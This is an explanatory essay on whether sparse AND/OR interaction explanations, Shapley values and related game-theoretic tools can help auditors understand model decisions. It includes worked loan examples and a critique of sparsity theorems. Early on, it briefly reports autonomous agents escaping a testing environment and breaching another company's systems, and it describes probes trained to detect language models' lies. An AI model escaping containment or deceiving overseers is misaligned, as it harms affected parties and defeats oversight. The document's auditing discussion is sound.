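# Can sparse interaction-based explanations show an auditor how a model decides?

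## What does an auditor need to know, and what is an interaction?

An interaction-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's output as a sum of effects, each belonging to a set of input parts that must occur together. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example "he is a green hand". Neither "green" nor "hand" suggests a beginner, but the pair does, so a network that has learned the idiom should show an effect for the pair that it doesn't show for either word alone. The approach is part of explainable AI, which tries to explain in usable terms why a neural network produced a given output, and its mathematics comes from cooperative game theory. Some researchers also hold that a trained network relies on only a small number of such combinations, which amount to symbolic patterns of inference. If they are right, an auditor could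 read a short list of combinations instead of millions or billions of parameters.

An auditor must judge whether a model's decisions rest on acceptable reasons, with or without access to its internals. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs, while a developer's own staff may see the internals and the training process. Outside investigations can be narrow even after a serious incident, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not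 query the main model involved.

### The auditor's three questions

Take a single decision, say a refused loan. The auditor wants to know three things about it:

1. Which inputs, in which combinations, move this decision?
2. Does the same dependence hold on other cases?
3. Which internal computation or aim produced it?

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. If masking an applicant's postcode turns a refusal into an approval, the auditor has learned about one file and needs to test more to find out whether the model regularly responds this way. Such tests cannot establish how the model computes its answers internally, since two models can respond identically to every change an auditor tries and still compute their answers differently. Aims are even harder to infer from behaviour, because a language model may produce the same false answer out of ignorance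 or in order to mislead.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that different audit tasks call for different resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how far each probe could see into the audited model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups, which involves many cases, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. When the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one, access to hidden layers was decisive. In the last task, the probes had to spot lies told by four large language models. Access to a first hidden layer made the crucial difference, while extra data and computing power helped modestly. More access did not always help with kinds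 of lie that the probe was not trained on. These results cover one family of probes, and a cleverer auditor might do better with less. Still, they give some reason to expect that a method using only inputs and outputs will have more trouble with lies than with group differences.

### Masking and the output score

To measure what a part of the input contributes, an auditor removes it and runs the model again. The auditor first divides the input into input variables, the units to keep or remove, which are words or phrases in a prompt and patches in an image. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) pick ten words or phrases from each prompt and ten patches from each image.

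Masking an input variable means replacing it with a baseline value meant to carry no information. The choice of baseline depends on the data. Li and Zhang used each variable's average over the dataset for tables and for photographs of faces and birds, but set masked pixels to zero for handwritten digits. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) replace a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside a language model, with a fixed baseline vector. Ten variables, each either present or masked, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a single input.

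Each run must produce a single number, the output score. In this literature, the score is often the log-odds of a given answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, so a move from 90% to 99% raises the score about as much as a move from 50% to 90%. For a language model, the answer is usually the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

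An auditor who can only chat with the model can't carry out either step in exactly this way. Replacing an embedding requires access to the model's internals, and calculating log-odds requires its probabilities. The auditor could use a filler word instead and estimate the probabilities by asking many times, but that is a different and noisier measurement.

### One score per input

The simplest explanations are first-order attributions, which give each input variable one score. The Shapley value is the best-known rule for computing these scores. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to evaluate in advance what a player could expect from a multiplayer game (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). To apply it to a model, the auditor treats input variables as players and the output score as the winnings. The auditor starts with every variable masked, unmasks them one at a time, and notes how much the output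 score changes when a given variable is unmasked. The variable's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) lists four axioms that only this rule satisfies. A player who never adds anything gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and a player's share in a sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each. These axioms are appealing for dividing credit, but a fair division of credit is not necessarily a good description of a decision, as a small example shows.

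Suppose a model screens loan files and its score measures how strong the case for refusal is. Three phrases in a file can each be present or masked: a missed payment (a), a postcode (b) and a surname (c). The middle column of the table gives the model's score for every combination.

| Phrases present | Model's score | Additive twin's score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 2/3 |
| b | 0 | 7/6 |
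| c | 0 | 7/6 |
| a, b | 1 | 11/6 |
| a, c | 1 | 11/6 |
| b, c | 3 | 7/3 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 3 |

Three phrases can be switched on in six orders, and a phrase's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across them. The missed payment adds 1 in the four orders where it is not last and 0 in the two where it is, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3. The postcode adds 0 in the three orders where it comes before the surname, 2 in the two orders where it comes last, and 3 in the one order where it comes after the surname but before the missed payment, so its value is 7/6. The surname also gets 7/6 because it affects the score in the same way as the postcode. The three values add up to the full score of 3.

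A second model simply adds these weights for whichever phrases are present. Its scores are in the right-hand column, and its Shapley values are also 2/3, 7/6 and 7/6. If both models refuse the loan at a score of 1.5 or more, the additive model refuses any file with at least two of the three phrases, while the original refuses only files with both the postcode and the surname, whether or not there is a missed payment. An auditor looking for discrimination would care which model was in use, but the Shapley values are the same for both. They also mislead about the full file, because masking the missed payment leaves the original model's score at 3 even though the missed payment has a Shapley value of 2/3.

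### What the combinations add

An interaction is an effect on the output score assigned to a set of input variables, and its order is the number of variables in the set. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal explain the two-variable case in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* using players in a game. Two players complement each other if they achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, and they are partly redundant if they achieve less. In the loan example, the postcode and the surname score 0 each and 3 together, so their interaction is 3. The missed payment scores 1 alone, the postcode scores 0 alone, and the two score 1 together, so they have no interaction. Fujimoto and colleagues add that a serious index should also consider how the two players behave when other players are present, and there is more than one reasonable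 way to do that.

Subtracting the effects of smaller sets leaves the loan model with interactions of 1 for the missed payment, 3 for the postcode and surname together, and −1 for all three. The −1 arises because the missed payment adds nothing once the other two phrases are present. The additive twin has only three effects, each of order one. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. The postcode therefore gets half of 3 and a third of −1, which is 7/6 again. An auditor who sees only the 7/6 cannot tell whether it is the postcode's own effect or its share of joint effects.

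The example is tiny, but larger models can have the same problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline and which, when a model has no interactions, score each input as if it stood alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based method, both meet these conditions. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, they proved that infinitely many pairs of models share an attribution but respond in arbitrarily different ways when one input changes. A user who has only the attribution may do no better than random guessing at telling such models apart. They recommend choosing a concrete question first and then querying the model repeatedly. This also applies to interactions. An auditor who only wants to know whether the surname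 changes one refusal can mask the surname and check whether the model still refuses.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures what Shapley values leave out. It treats the Shapley value as a projection of the full game onto a simpler additive one and computes the residual, the part that the projection drops. A large residual is a warning against reading too much into the scores.

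In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, a version of the trolley problem with the moral dilemma removed, so that one answer was plainly correct. The model answered correctly 8% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the failure to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", yet replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the model's prediction. Their own method, SPEX, found a strong joint effect between two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. Their account does not report a control that replaced four other words, so the result only suggests that this particular combination matters. It is stronger evidence against the single-word scores.

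### Looking inside the model

Shapley values and interactions both come from changing the input and watching the output. Circuit analysis, the main alternative for questions about internal computation, traces and tests the internal components and connections that produce a behaviour. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and intervenes while the model runs. The intervention may switch off one attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, or replace its activity with activity recorded on another input. If the behaviour changes, the researcher includes the head in the circuit and goes on to test the components that feed it. Butler and colleagues note that this is the same basic operation as masking an input, which also removes something and measures the change. Circuit analysis removes internal components, however, so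 it requires access to the inside of the model. Zhang and colleagues regard interactions as a property of the whole network rather than of particular neurons or a circuit, so a list of interactions does not show how the internal components are connected.

### From game theory to a claim about neural networks

Interactions were studied in game theory long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 1963, John Harsanyi defined the "dividends" of a game, one number for every coalition of players, which Ren and colleagues compute for networks. Guillermo Owen later defined an index for pairs of players, which Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered about twenty years afterwards. Michel Grabisch extended this index to coalitions of any size, and Roubens and Grabisch (1999) gave axioms for the idea of interaction in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*.

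Much of the early demand for a definition of interaction came from multicriteria decision making, where someone has to rank options on several criteria. A school that scores applicants on both mathematics and physics, for instance, may count the same talent twice. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens observed in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that everyone in the field accepted that criteria interact, but that practitioners often assumed independence because they had no precise definition of interaction. First-order attribution has left explainable AI in a similar position, because it scores each feature individually and does not report interactions.

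Most of the work on the strong claim about neural networks comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. By 2023, Ren and colleagues, who belong to the group, counted more than fifteen papers in about three years. The group claims that for a given input, the interactions add up to the model's output on every masked version of that input, that only a few interactions have non-negligible effects, and that those few are the symbolic patterns the network uses to infer its answer. "Symbolic" means a small number of explicit combinations rather than a great many fuzzy features. In a language model analyzed by Lou and colleagues, for example, the pair "strong" and "spatial" adds 0.87 to the score for "variation" as the next word.

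The group has not always stated the last part equally strongly. Li and Zhang seriously considered that an interaction might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output that corresponds to nothing in the network. Lou and colleagues wrote as if experiments and theorems had settled the question. Two months later, Zhang and colleagues claimed that networks in general can be rewritten as sparse symbolic interactions, but acknowledged that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function".

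Researchers outside the group tend to have smaller ambitions. Butler and colleagues also find that few interactions drive the output and that most of these involve few variables. They use this finding to make the search computationally feasible, and they judge the resulting explanation by its faithfulness, meaning how well it predicts the model's output on unseen masked inputs. A faithful list of interactions would already help with the auditor's question about combinations. But an auditor can treat the list as the model's reasons only if the symbolic part of the claim is also true.

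## How is a model's output divided into AND and OR interactions?

The loan model's interactions of 1, 3 and −1 came from subtracting the effects of smaller sets from those of larger ones. A single formula does this for sets of any size. An auditor who has the model's score for every masked version of an input can apply the formula using only addition and subtraction.

### The AND interaction

An AND interaction is an effect that is present only when every variable in a set is present. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. Let *v*(*T*) be the output score when the variables in *T* are present and all others are masked. The AND interaction of a set *S* is

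*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*), added up over every subset *T* of *S*,

where |*S*| is the number of variables in *S*. The subsets include *S* itself and the empty set ∅, which stands for the fully masked input. The sign is positive when *T* leaves out an even number of the variables in *S*, and negative when it leaves out an odd number. For a pair, the formula gives *v*(*ab*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(∅). The last term is there because subtracting both single scores takes away the fully masked score once too often.

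In the loan example, *a* is the missed payment, *b* the postcode and *c* the surname. The formula gives:

| Set | Calculation | AND interaction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| a, c | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| b, c | 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 3 |
| a, b, c | 3 − 1 − 1 − 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 | −1 |

The auditor can recover the score for any of the eight versions of the file by adding up the interactions of every set whose members are all present. The fully masked file, the postcode alone and the surname alone each score 0. The missed payment scores 1, whether alone, with the postcode or with the surname. The postcode and surname together score 3, and the full file scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

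The −1 means that the missed payment reduces the interaction between the postcode and surname by 1. It does not mean that the three phrases together count in the applicant's favour. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) lists a property that supports this reading. When a variable is added to a set, the new set's interaction equals the original set's interaction with that variable present, minus its interaction with that variable masked. The postcode and surname have an interaction of 3 when the missed payment is masked and 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 when it is present, a difference of −1. So the 3 in the table is the pair's effect when everything else is masked. In the real file, masking the postcode and surname lowers the score by only 2, from 3 to 1.

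Since the Shapley value shares each interaction equally among its members, the table also gives back the missed payment's 2/3, as 1 − 1/3.

### Why the match is always exact

The interactions reproduced all eight scores and would have done so for any scores, a property called universal matching. To prove it, we add up the interactions of all subsets of any set *T* of present variables. Substituting the formula for each interaction gives a sum of scores *v*(*L*), where *L* is a subset of *T*. Each *v*(*L*) appears once for every set *S* that contains *L* and lies inside *T*.

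Suppose *T* has *k* variables that *L* lacks. Adding *m* of them to *L* gives one of the sets *S*, and *v*(*L*) then carries the sign (−1)^*m*. There are C(*k*, *m*) ways to choose those *m* variables, so the signs add up to

Σ C(*k*, *m*) × (−1)^*m* = (1 − 1)^*k*, with *m* running from 0 to *k*.

This is 0 whenever *k* is at least 1, so the scores for all smaller sets cancel. Only the *L* = *T* term is left, with coefficient 1, so the total is *v*(*T*). *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for language models in the same way.

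No other set of AND interactions would reproduce the model's score on every masked input. The empty set's interaction must equal the score when all variables are masked. That fixes the interaction of each single variable, which then fixes those of the pairs, and so on for larger sets.

This identity is called Möbius inversion, and its proof doesn't depend on any property of neural networks. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) uses it for cooperative games in general, where *v* is any rule that gives each group of players a value. It would hold equally well for a table of random numbers, and it holds for untrained networks. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, computed interactions for networks with random initial parameters and found mostly interactions of medium order. Cheng,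 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, describe these as noise that disappears early in training. Because the match is exact both before and after training, it is not evidence about what the network has learned.

Qin and colleagues nevertheless argue from the theorem that because the interactions add up to the output, they can be considered the inference patterns that make up a language model's internal logic. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) more cautiously write that the theorem "partially guarantees" such a reading. But the theorem alone supports neither claim, since it would also hold for a model with no logic at all. In discussing older methods that fit a simple model to a network's outputs, Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a good match does not guarantee that the simple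 model and the network use the same inference patterns. Their case for interactions therefore also needs other properties, above all that only a few interactions are strong.

The match also holds only for masked versions of one input. The loan table reproduces the model's outputs for eight versions of one applicant's file, but it does not predict the output for any other applicant.

### OR interactions

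AND interactions can describe any set of scores, but sometimes clumsily. Suppose a model scores a film review at −2 if it contains "boring", "disappointing" or both, and at 0 otherwise. The AND interactions are −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. A reader could take the +2 to mean that the two words together make the review more positive, when it only corrects for counting the same complaint twice.

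An OR interaction is an effect that is present when at least one variable in a set is present. In the review, a single OR interaction of −2 for the two words covers everything. With *N* for the set of all input variables, the formula for a non-empty set *S* is

*I*ₒᵣ(*S*) = −Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*N* without *T*), added up over every subset *T* of *S*.

The OR formula is the AND formula with a minus sign in front and with present and masked variables swapped. It starts from the full input and masks variables, instead of starting from a fully masked input and unmasking them.

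OR interactions also match every output exactly. The score for a set *T* of present variables equals *v*(∅) plus the OR interactions of all sets that share at least one variable with *T*. The proof uses the AND interactions of a reversed game, in which a variable counts as present when it is masked. By universal matching, *v*(*T*) is the sum of these reversed interactions over all sets that share no variable with *T*. Their sum over all sets is the fully masked score *v*(∅), so *v*(*T*) is *v*(∅) minus the reversed interactions of the sets that do share a variable with *T*. Each OR interaction is a reversed interaction with its sign changed, so *v*(*T*) is *v*(∅) plus the OR interactions of those same sets.

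### Splitting the output into two parts

A real model may contain both kinds of pattern, so current methods use both kinds of interaction. Chen and colleagues extract them as follows:

1. Run the model on every masked version of the input and record the scores.
2. Split each score *v*(*T*) into an AND part, ½*v*(*T*) + γ(*T*), and an OR part, ½*v*(*T*) − γ(*T*). The number γ(*T*) is adjustable, and there is one for each masked version.
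3. Compute AND interactions from the AND parts and OR interactions from the OR parts.
4. Adjust all the γ values to make the total strength of the interactions, meaning the sum of their absolute values, as small as possible.
5. Keep the salient interactions, whose strength exceeds a threshold such as 5% of the strongest one, and drop the rest.

The two parts add up to *v*(*T*) for any choice of γ(*T*), so the match is exact before step 5. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, counts the fully masked score in the AND part.

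Step 4 uses total strength because it tends to push many interactions to zero, as in LASSO, a standard statistical method for finding models with few terms. What it cannot do is find the one correct split, because the outputs do not determine one. Ten variables give 1,024 scores to match and 2,048 interactions to match them with. Here are three exact explanations of the same loan model:

| Set | AND only | OR only | Mixed |
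|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a, b | 0 | 1 | 1 (OR) |
| a, c | 0 | 1 | 1 (OR) |
| b, c | 3 | −2 | 2 (AND) |
| a, b, c | −1 | −1 | −1 (OR) |
| **Total strength** | **5** | **9** | **5** |

The method starts with every γ at zero, which gives half of the AND-only list plus half of the OR-only list, for a total strength of 7. Adjusting γ can lower the total to 5 at best, and the AND-only list and the mixed list both reach that minimum. An auditor would read these two lists quite differently. In the AND-only list, the missed payment has an effect of its own, and the postcode and surname have a joint effect of 3. In the mixed list, the missed payment appears only as an alternative to other phrases, and the postcode and surname have a joint effect of 2. The AND-only list has three entries and the mixed list has four, but this doesn't break the tie because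 the method minimizes total strength, not the number of entries.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, make the same point with a small logical function that takes four interactions to explain if OR is allowed and six if it isn't. They justify choosing the sparsest split by Occam's razor, arguing that people usually consider the simplest explanation the most faithful. That is a reasonable rule for writing a readable explanation, but a weaker reason to think the network computes its answer that way. The rule also doesn't produce a single answer in practice. When they ran the extraction twice on the same sentence and the same BERT model, changing only the starting values of γ, the 100 strongest interactions from the two runs overlapped by only 21%.

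Their remedy is to explain several networks together, all trained for the same task. The revised objective penalizes the strongest version of each interaction across the networks and adds a smaller penalty on every version, so an interaction that the networks share is penalized less per network than one that only a single network has. The resulting lists agree better between models, but partly because the objective rewards agreement. An auditor examining one model also gets an explanation that depends partly on which other models were included.

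### What happens to the exact match

The final list is shorter than the exact one and matches the model's output less closely. Part of the mismatch comes from the treatment of noise. An interaction of order *m* combines 2^*m* scores, so their small independent errors accumulate. Chen, Lou and colleagues show that if the noise in each score has variance σ², the noise in the interaction has variance 2^*m* × σ². At order ten, the typical error is 32 times the error in a single score.

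To keep such noise out of the list, the extraction can also learn a small correction to each score. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the correction to 2% of the difference between the scores for the full and fully masked inputs. Li and Zhang had suggested 5%, describing the choice as a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness. The interactions then match the corrected scores exactly, but match the real scores only to within the chosen limit.

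Dropping weak interactions makes the match even less exact. Each dropped interaction leaves an error in every masked version where it would have been active, although errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the AND-only loan list, a threshold of 5% of the strongest interaction removes nothing, but a 40% threshold would remove the 1 and the −1 and leave only the pair's 3. The shortened list still gives the right score for the full file, because the two missing numbers cancel there. But it gives 0 instead of 1 for the missed payment alone, with only the postcode, or with only the surname. An auditor who checked the list only against the full file would miss all three errors.

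Many weak interactions can also add up to a large total. Chen and colleagues gave an assault case to SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a language model trained on legal texts. The 50 strongest of the 2,048 interactions had an average strength of 0.078, and the rest averaged 0.005. The 50 therefore have a total strength of 3.9, while the other 1,998 have a total of about 10. The error from dropping the weaker interactions is probably much smaller than 10, since positive and negative effects offset each other, but the averages alone do not show that the 50 strongest predict the model's output well.

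To check whether a shortened list of interactions still matches the model, an auditor has to compare the two on masked inputs. Qin and colleagues did this for several language models and report minimal error when they kept only the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions. The theorem guarantees an exact match only for the full list. A table of random scores would generally need far more of its interactions, so whether trained networks can reliably be summarized this briefly has to be tested by experiment.

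### The cost of exact computation

Every additional variable doubles the number of times the model has to run:

| Input variables | Masked versions to run | AND and OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 2.15 billion |

Computing the interactions for one decision is manageable with ten variables, but twenty would take about a million runs of the model, and even a short loan file has far more than twenty words. Li and colleagues call the full computation "intolerable" for images. They used ten patches per image and ten words per sentence, and their language-model experiments on 100 sentences took six to eight hours.

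Two methods are commonly used to keep the number of variables down. One merges related words into a phrase and treats it as a single variable, which hides any interaction inside the phrase. The other selects a few variables and keeps everything else as fixed background. Li and colleagues sampled words at random after excluding those without a specific meaning, but chose image patches by their Integrated Gradients scores. Their choice of patches relies on the kind of single-feature score that interactions are supposed to improve on. Chen and colleagues had two senior legal experts choose ten phrases per case.

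The effects an auditor finds can depend on which phrases are never masked. Suppose the auditor of the loan model studies only the missed payment and the postcode, and the surname stays in the file throughout. The four scores are 0 with both phrases masked, 1 with only the missed payment present, 3 with only the postcode present and 3 with both. The AND formula gives 1 for the missed payment, 3 for the postcode and −1 for the two together. These numbers match all four scores, but the joint effect of postcode and surname now looks like an effect of the postcode alone. An auditor who suspects a particular combination therefore has to treat every phrase in it as a variable.

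Faster algorithms can handle longer inputs by running the model on only some of the masked versions and searching for a small number of strong interactions. They save time only to the extent that the model's output is sparse.

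## Do trained networks produce only a few strong interactions?

A short list of interactions can replace the full one only if most interactions are close to zero. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren and colleagues proved a theorem about when this happens and counted the strong interactions in three language models. The counts are low, but I think the theorem explains less of this result than the paper suggests.

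### The theorem

Let *n* be the number of input variables and ū(*m*) the average score over all masked versions that keep exactly *m* of them, measured from the score of the fully masked input. With ten words, ū(3) is an average over 120 versions. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. No interaction involves more than *M* variables, where *M* is less than *n*.
2. The average score never falls as the model sees more of the input, so ū(*m*′) ≤ ū(*m*) whenever *m*′ ≤ *m*.
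3. The average score does not collapse under masking. For some positive constant *p*, ū(*m*′) ≥ (*m*′/*m*)^*p* × ū(*m*).

A model given half the words keeps at least half of its average score if *p* is 1, and at least a quarter if *p* is 2. Ren and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that a pattern needing 100 variables would usually be overfitted. They defend the other two by pointing out that objects in real images are often partly hidden, and a well-trained classifier should still handle such images.

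Under these assumptions, the number of salient interactions of order *k* is at most

|*A*(*k*)| / (τ × |η(*k*)|).

Here τ is the threshold for salience, and *A*(*k*) is the sum of all interactions of order *k*, with their signs. The ratio η(*k*) is *A*(*k*) divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is 1 if they are all positive and 0 if the positive and negative ones cancel exactly. According to the theorem, *A*(*k*) grows roughly like *n*^(*p*+δ), where δ is a correction from the proof. If *p* + δ stays small, the number of salient interactions grows far more slowly than the number of possible ones, which doubles with every added variable.

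The proof has four steps:

1. An interaction of order *k* is active only when all *k* of its variables are present. This happens in a fraction C(*m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) of the versions that keep *m* variables, so ū(*m*) is the sum of C(*m*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) × *A*(*k*) over all orders *k* up to *M*.
2. The third assumption, with *m*′ = 1, gives ū(*m*) ≤ *m*^*p* × ū(1). The second gives ū(*m*) ≥ 0. Every average therefore lies between these two limits.
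3. The averages for *m* = *n*, *n* − 1, and so on down to *n* − *M* determine all the sums *A*(*k*). Writing each sum in powers of *n* and applying the limits gives the growth rate.
4. By the definition of η(*k*), the total strength of the order-*k* interactions is |*A*(*k*)|/|η(*k*)|. Each salient interaction accounts for at least τ of that total, which limits how many there can be.

The fourth step is true of any list of numbers, because a limit on their total size also limits how many of them can be large. The first three steps therefore have to show that the total is small, and they don't always do so.

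Suppose a model has ten input variables and scores 1 if at least one of the first nine is present, and 0 otherwise. No interaction involves more than nine variables. The average score is 0.9 with one variable present and 1 with two or more, so it never falls as variables are added. The third assumption holds for any *p* of about 0.152 or higher, so the model comfortably meets all three assumptions. Yet every non-empty subset of the nine variables has an AND interaction of +1 or −1, which makes 511 equally strong interactions that no threshold can separate.

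This doesn't contradict the theorem, because δ can grow to allow it. η(*k*) doesn't reveal the cancellation, because interactions of the same order all have the same sign, so its absolute value is 1 at every order. The cancellation happens between orders, where the sums are 9, −36, 84, −126, 126, −84, 36, −9 and 1, which add up to 1. Each added variable roughly doubles the largest of these sums.

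### Counts in three language models

Ren and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each model predicted the next meaningful word after a prompt of about 30 words or more. Ten meaningful words in each prompt served as input variables, and the other words stayed fixed. An AND interaction counted as salient if it was more than 5% as strong as the strongest one.

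| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples meeting the second assumption | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of salient interactions | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 52.4 | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| Average derived bound | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |
| Average number where the second assumption fails | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

On average, 3% to 5% of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient. If the scores were independent random numbers, well over half would pass the same threshold. The models' outputs clearly have a lot of structure, although the standard deviations show that some sentences have many more salient interactions than others.

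Some choices in the experiment favour short lists of interactions. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences for which the model predicted a word like "the" or showed little confidence. They also allowed a noise correction to each score of up to 4% of the difference between the scores for the full and fully masked inputs, and chose the corrections that made the interactions sparsest. An interaction of order five combines 32 scores, so the corrections could in principle change it by up to 1.28 times that difference. They can't change every interaction by that much at once, because interactions share scores. Still, the corrections may have removed some weak but real effects along with the noise.

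The 5% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Ren and colleagues argue in an appendix that most interactions below it are really zero, but they also report that strengths below it fall off roughly exponentially, which suggests a gradual decline with no natural cutoff. If strengths declined at a single exponential rate across the whole list, lowering the threshold to 1% would include about 50% more interactions.

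With ten variables, setting *M* to 9 excludes only one of the 1,024 interactions, the one involving all ten words. The estimated *p* was around 0.9 to 1.5, so the third assumption was reasonable for these models. But the samples that failed the second assumption also had fairly few salient interactions, so the assumptions are not necessary for sparsity. The nine-variable OR shows that they do not guarantee it either.

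The real counts fall well below the derived bounds, but they had to come out below them because *A*(*k*) and η(*k*) must be calculated from the interactions themselves. With measured values, the bound is the interactions' total strength divided by the threshold. For OPT-1.3B, a bound of 197.8 at a 5% threshold corresponds to a total of about 9.9 times the strongest interaction. If the strengths declined exponentially and reached 5% of the strongest at about the 29th interaction, they would total 9.6 times the strongest. The bound thus appears to reflect how quickly the measured strengths decline rather than predict it.

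Ren and colleagues say their theory guarantees sparsity without anyone having to compute the interactions, and they suggest checking the second and third assumptions on a sample of masked inputs. That check takes little compute, but it doesn't give the value of η(*k*).

### When positive and negative interactions cancel

When η(*k*) is small, a model can meet the theorem's assumptions and still have a very large number of strong interactions. Suppose each of ten variables adds 1 to a model's score, and each of the 252 possible sets of five variables also has an AND interaction, +1 for half of the sets and −1 for the other half. The five-variable interactions sum to zero, so they leave every average unchanged and ū(*m*) is still exactly *m*. All three assumptions hold, with *M* = 5 and *p* = 1, but the model has 262 equally strong interactions. Since η(5) is zero, the theorem sets no limit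 on the number of order-five interactions.

The second and third assumptions concern only averages. With ten variables, there are 1,024 scores but only eleven averages, so models with the same averages can have very different scores. Ren and colleagues remark that the spread of scores around each average does not affect their proof, but it does affect η(*k*), and therefore the number the proof gives.

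Later papers from the group tend to leave η out when they restate the result. Ren and colleagues' paper on training dynamics gives a bound that grows like *n*^ξ/τ, with ξ between 1.9 and 2.2. Cheng and colleagues write that only about *n*^*p* interactions are salient, with *p* between 1.5 and 2. Neither formula shows that the bound gets looser when interactions cancel.

Zhang and colleagues restored η in their 2026 version of the theory and measured average values of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. If one sign dominates to the same degree in every order, an η of 0.376 means that about 69% of the strength has one sign and 31% the other. That value makes the bound 2.7 times looser than it would be without cancellation, and 0.247 makes it four times looser. In about 3% of the language-model samples and 13% of the image samples, η was 0.1 or less, which loosens the bound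 at least tenfold. Tenfold loosening would raise a bound of 200 to 2,000, close to the 2,048 AND and OR interactions that ten variables allow.

This matters mainly for long inputs, where nobody can compute all the interactions and a reliable theorem would be most useful. With ten variables, researchers can count the interactions directly.

The 2026 theory handles the nine-variable OR. It drops the limit on order, allows OR interactions as well as AND interactions, and replaces the third assumption with a requirement that the average score change smoothly as more variables appear. The OR then takes one interaction instead of 511. But the example with 262 interactions still satisfies the new conditions, because its average score rises linearly.

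### Sparsity depends on the vocabulary

The OR example shows that a function can have a short description using one type of interaction and a long one using another. An OR over *m* variables becomes 2^*m* − 1 AND interactions, because sets of every size are needed to correct the miscounting left by smaller ones, as the pair of words did in the film review.

Parity is harder to describe with either type. Suppose a model with ten variables scores 1 when an odd number of them is present and 0 otherwise. The AND formula gives every non-empty set *S* an interaction of (−2)^(|*S*| − 1), which is 1 for a single variable, −2 for a pair and −512 for all ten. The OR interactions have the same strengths with opposite signs, so they don't help.

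A Fourier description, by contrast, uses terms whose sign depends on whether an even or odd number of a set's variables is present. It describes parity with two terms, a constant of ½ and a term for the full set that subtracts ½ when the number is even and adds ½ when it is odd. But an AND of *d* variables needs all 2^*d* Fourier terms, as Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*.

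| Function of ten variables | AND interactions | OR interactions | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| At least one present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
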